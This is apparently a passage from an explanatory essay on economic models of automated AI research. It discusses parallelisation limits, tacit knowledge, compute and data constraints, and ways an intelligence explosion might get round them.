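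Trammell gives two reasons why AI research is hard to divide. First, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but no single experiment finishes sooner unless the chips are faster. Second, researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicate work, learn from one another's results and spread out over different approaches.

AI systems doing research should coordinate more easily than human researchers, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their logs. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement from this. But copies of today's models also have the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

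After the one-time improvement, progress depends on how quickly parallelization technology develops. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard model still holds. If it grows more slowly than they do but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows only fast enough for steady exponential progress, automation can permanently raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

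Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers already compete to train quickly. Researchers could see at what group size the agents begin to duplicate one another's work, then repeat the test with better coordination tools. The time limit matters because ideas get harder to find as a project goes on, and without the limit, that slowdown could be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel.

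Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the same problem. An agent found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars, whereas human contributors kept making gains at a labour cost of about $2,500 per 1%. The agent's results come from a single run, in which METR increased the spending but not the number of agents. Still, they suggest that spending more on the same search soon stops helping.

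### Where tacit knowledge would fit

None of these models has a separate term for tacit knowledge. An economist could add one in at least two ways, and either would change the forecast.

Know-how could be a stock that grows only when researchers run experiments. There is some precedent in industries such as shipbuilding and aerospace, where Forethought notes that costs have fallen by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubled. Economists often attribute this to learning by doing. Suppose a laboratory has run 1,000 experiments and has enough chips for 1,000 more each year. It would double its experience in one year, but the next doubling would take two years and the one after that four. Adding a million AI researchers would not shorten these times. They could produce a burst of progress from existing know-how, but after that the laboratory could speed up only by getting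 more chips, using less computing power per experiment or learning more from each one.

Tacit knowledge could also be a form of judgement that increases effective compute. Whitfill and Wu's model already has a term that can represent this, which measures how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If a trial at a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the same chips provide 1,000 times as much effective compute. In the illustrative formula with *r* = −1, a thousandfold increase in labour only doubled research output. If judgement also multiplied effective compute by 2.3, the best model's score on *TasteVal*, output would rise to 4.6 times its original level.

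A one-time gain like this would not produce an explosion, however large it was, because judgement would have to keep improving as the AI did. If it improved in proportion to software quality, the fixed supply of chips would no longer be a bottleneck, and the outcome would again depend on the return in the standard model. More able AI researchers might well have better judgement, so on this view, ability could make up for a lack of experiments.

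Most economists who model automated AI research leave out tacit knowledge. They assume that an AI that matches an expert has all the expert's know-how, and that every copy does too. This may be reasonable for know-how that an AI can learn from logs and messages. But it creates a problem when they use past data to estimate the return to adding researchers. As the number of human researchers grew, the existing ones also gained experience, and economists attribute all the resulting progress to the growth in numbers. Copying an AI researcher increases the number of researchers without adding experience, so the true return could be lower than estimated. It could also be higher, because AI researchers don't retire and take their skills with them.

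### Chips, data centres and data

Economists hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of better software, but compute is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In the illustrative formula with *r* = −1, unlimited AI labour would double research output once, after which output could grow only as fast as compute. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would still be fast, although part of it would go to offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

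AI could also speed up the growth of compute, by designing better chips or by earning money to buy more of them, but construction is slow. xAI equipped its Memphis data centre within months, but with chips from existing factories. A new chip factory takes years to build, as TSMC's in Arizona did. In the first year or two of an intelligence explosion, AI companies would therefore mostly compete for chips from factories already running or under construction. Local opposition can add to the delay, and it ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

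Data might run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most progress in algorithms has been progress in data. Developers can gain from filtering out bad text only once, but AI may be able to keep producing new training problems.

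A shortage of data would probably slow AI research less than other uses of AI, because every experiment in AI research produces new data. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at much else. Such an AI might design excellent training methods but still have to wait for the results of biology experiments.

### Getting around the limits

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that able AI researchers would find ways to do research with fewer resources. The most promising way is to run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought adds that AI researchers could check each experiment for errors beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

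Some algorithmic improvements only work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, even perfect algorithms would be of little use until a company had enough compute to train a model large enough to benefit from them. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that favor large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If their supply of compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that improve small models.

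Simulation could replace some experiments. With an accurate simulator, the engineers in Trammell's factory could test many changes at once without stopping the production line. The nearest equivalent in AI research is a model that predicts experimental results. Such a model can extend the use of existing know-how, but it has to learn from real experiments. It will be least reliable for ideas unlike any it was trained on, so the most original ideas will still need real tests.

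AI can also get more work out of existing chips. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. These gains are limited, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If they speed up only one part of the work, Amdahl's law also limits the overall gain.

Long training runs may be easier to shorten than they seem. Forethought points out that if better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. By repeating this, it could keep shortening its training runs. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that if there were some minimum time between one generation of AI and the next, progress would eventually stop accelerating and settle into exponential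 growth, which could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a month and was twice as good as the last, AI would improve about 4,000-fold in a year.
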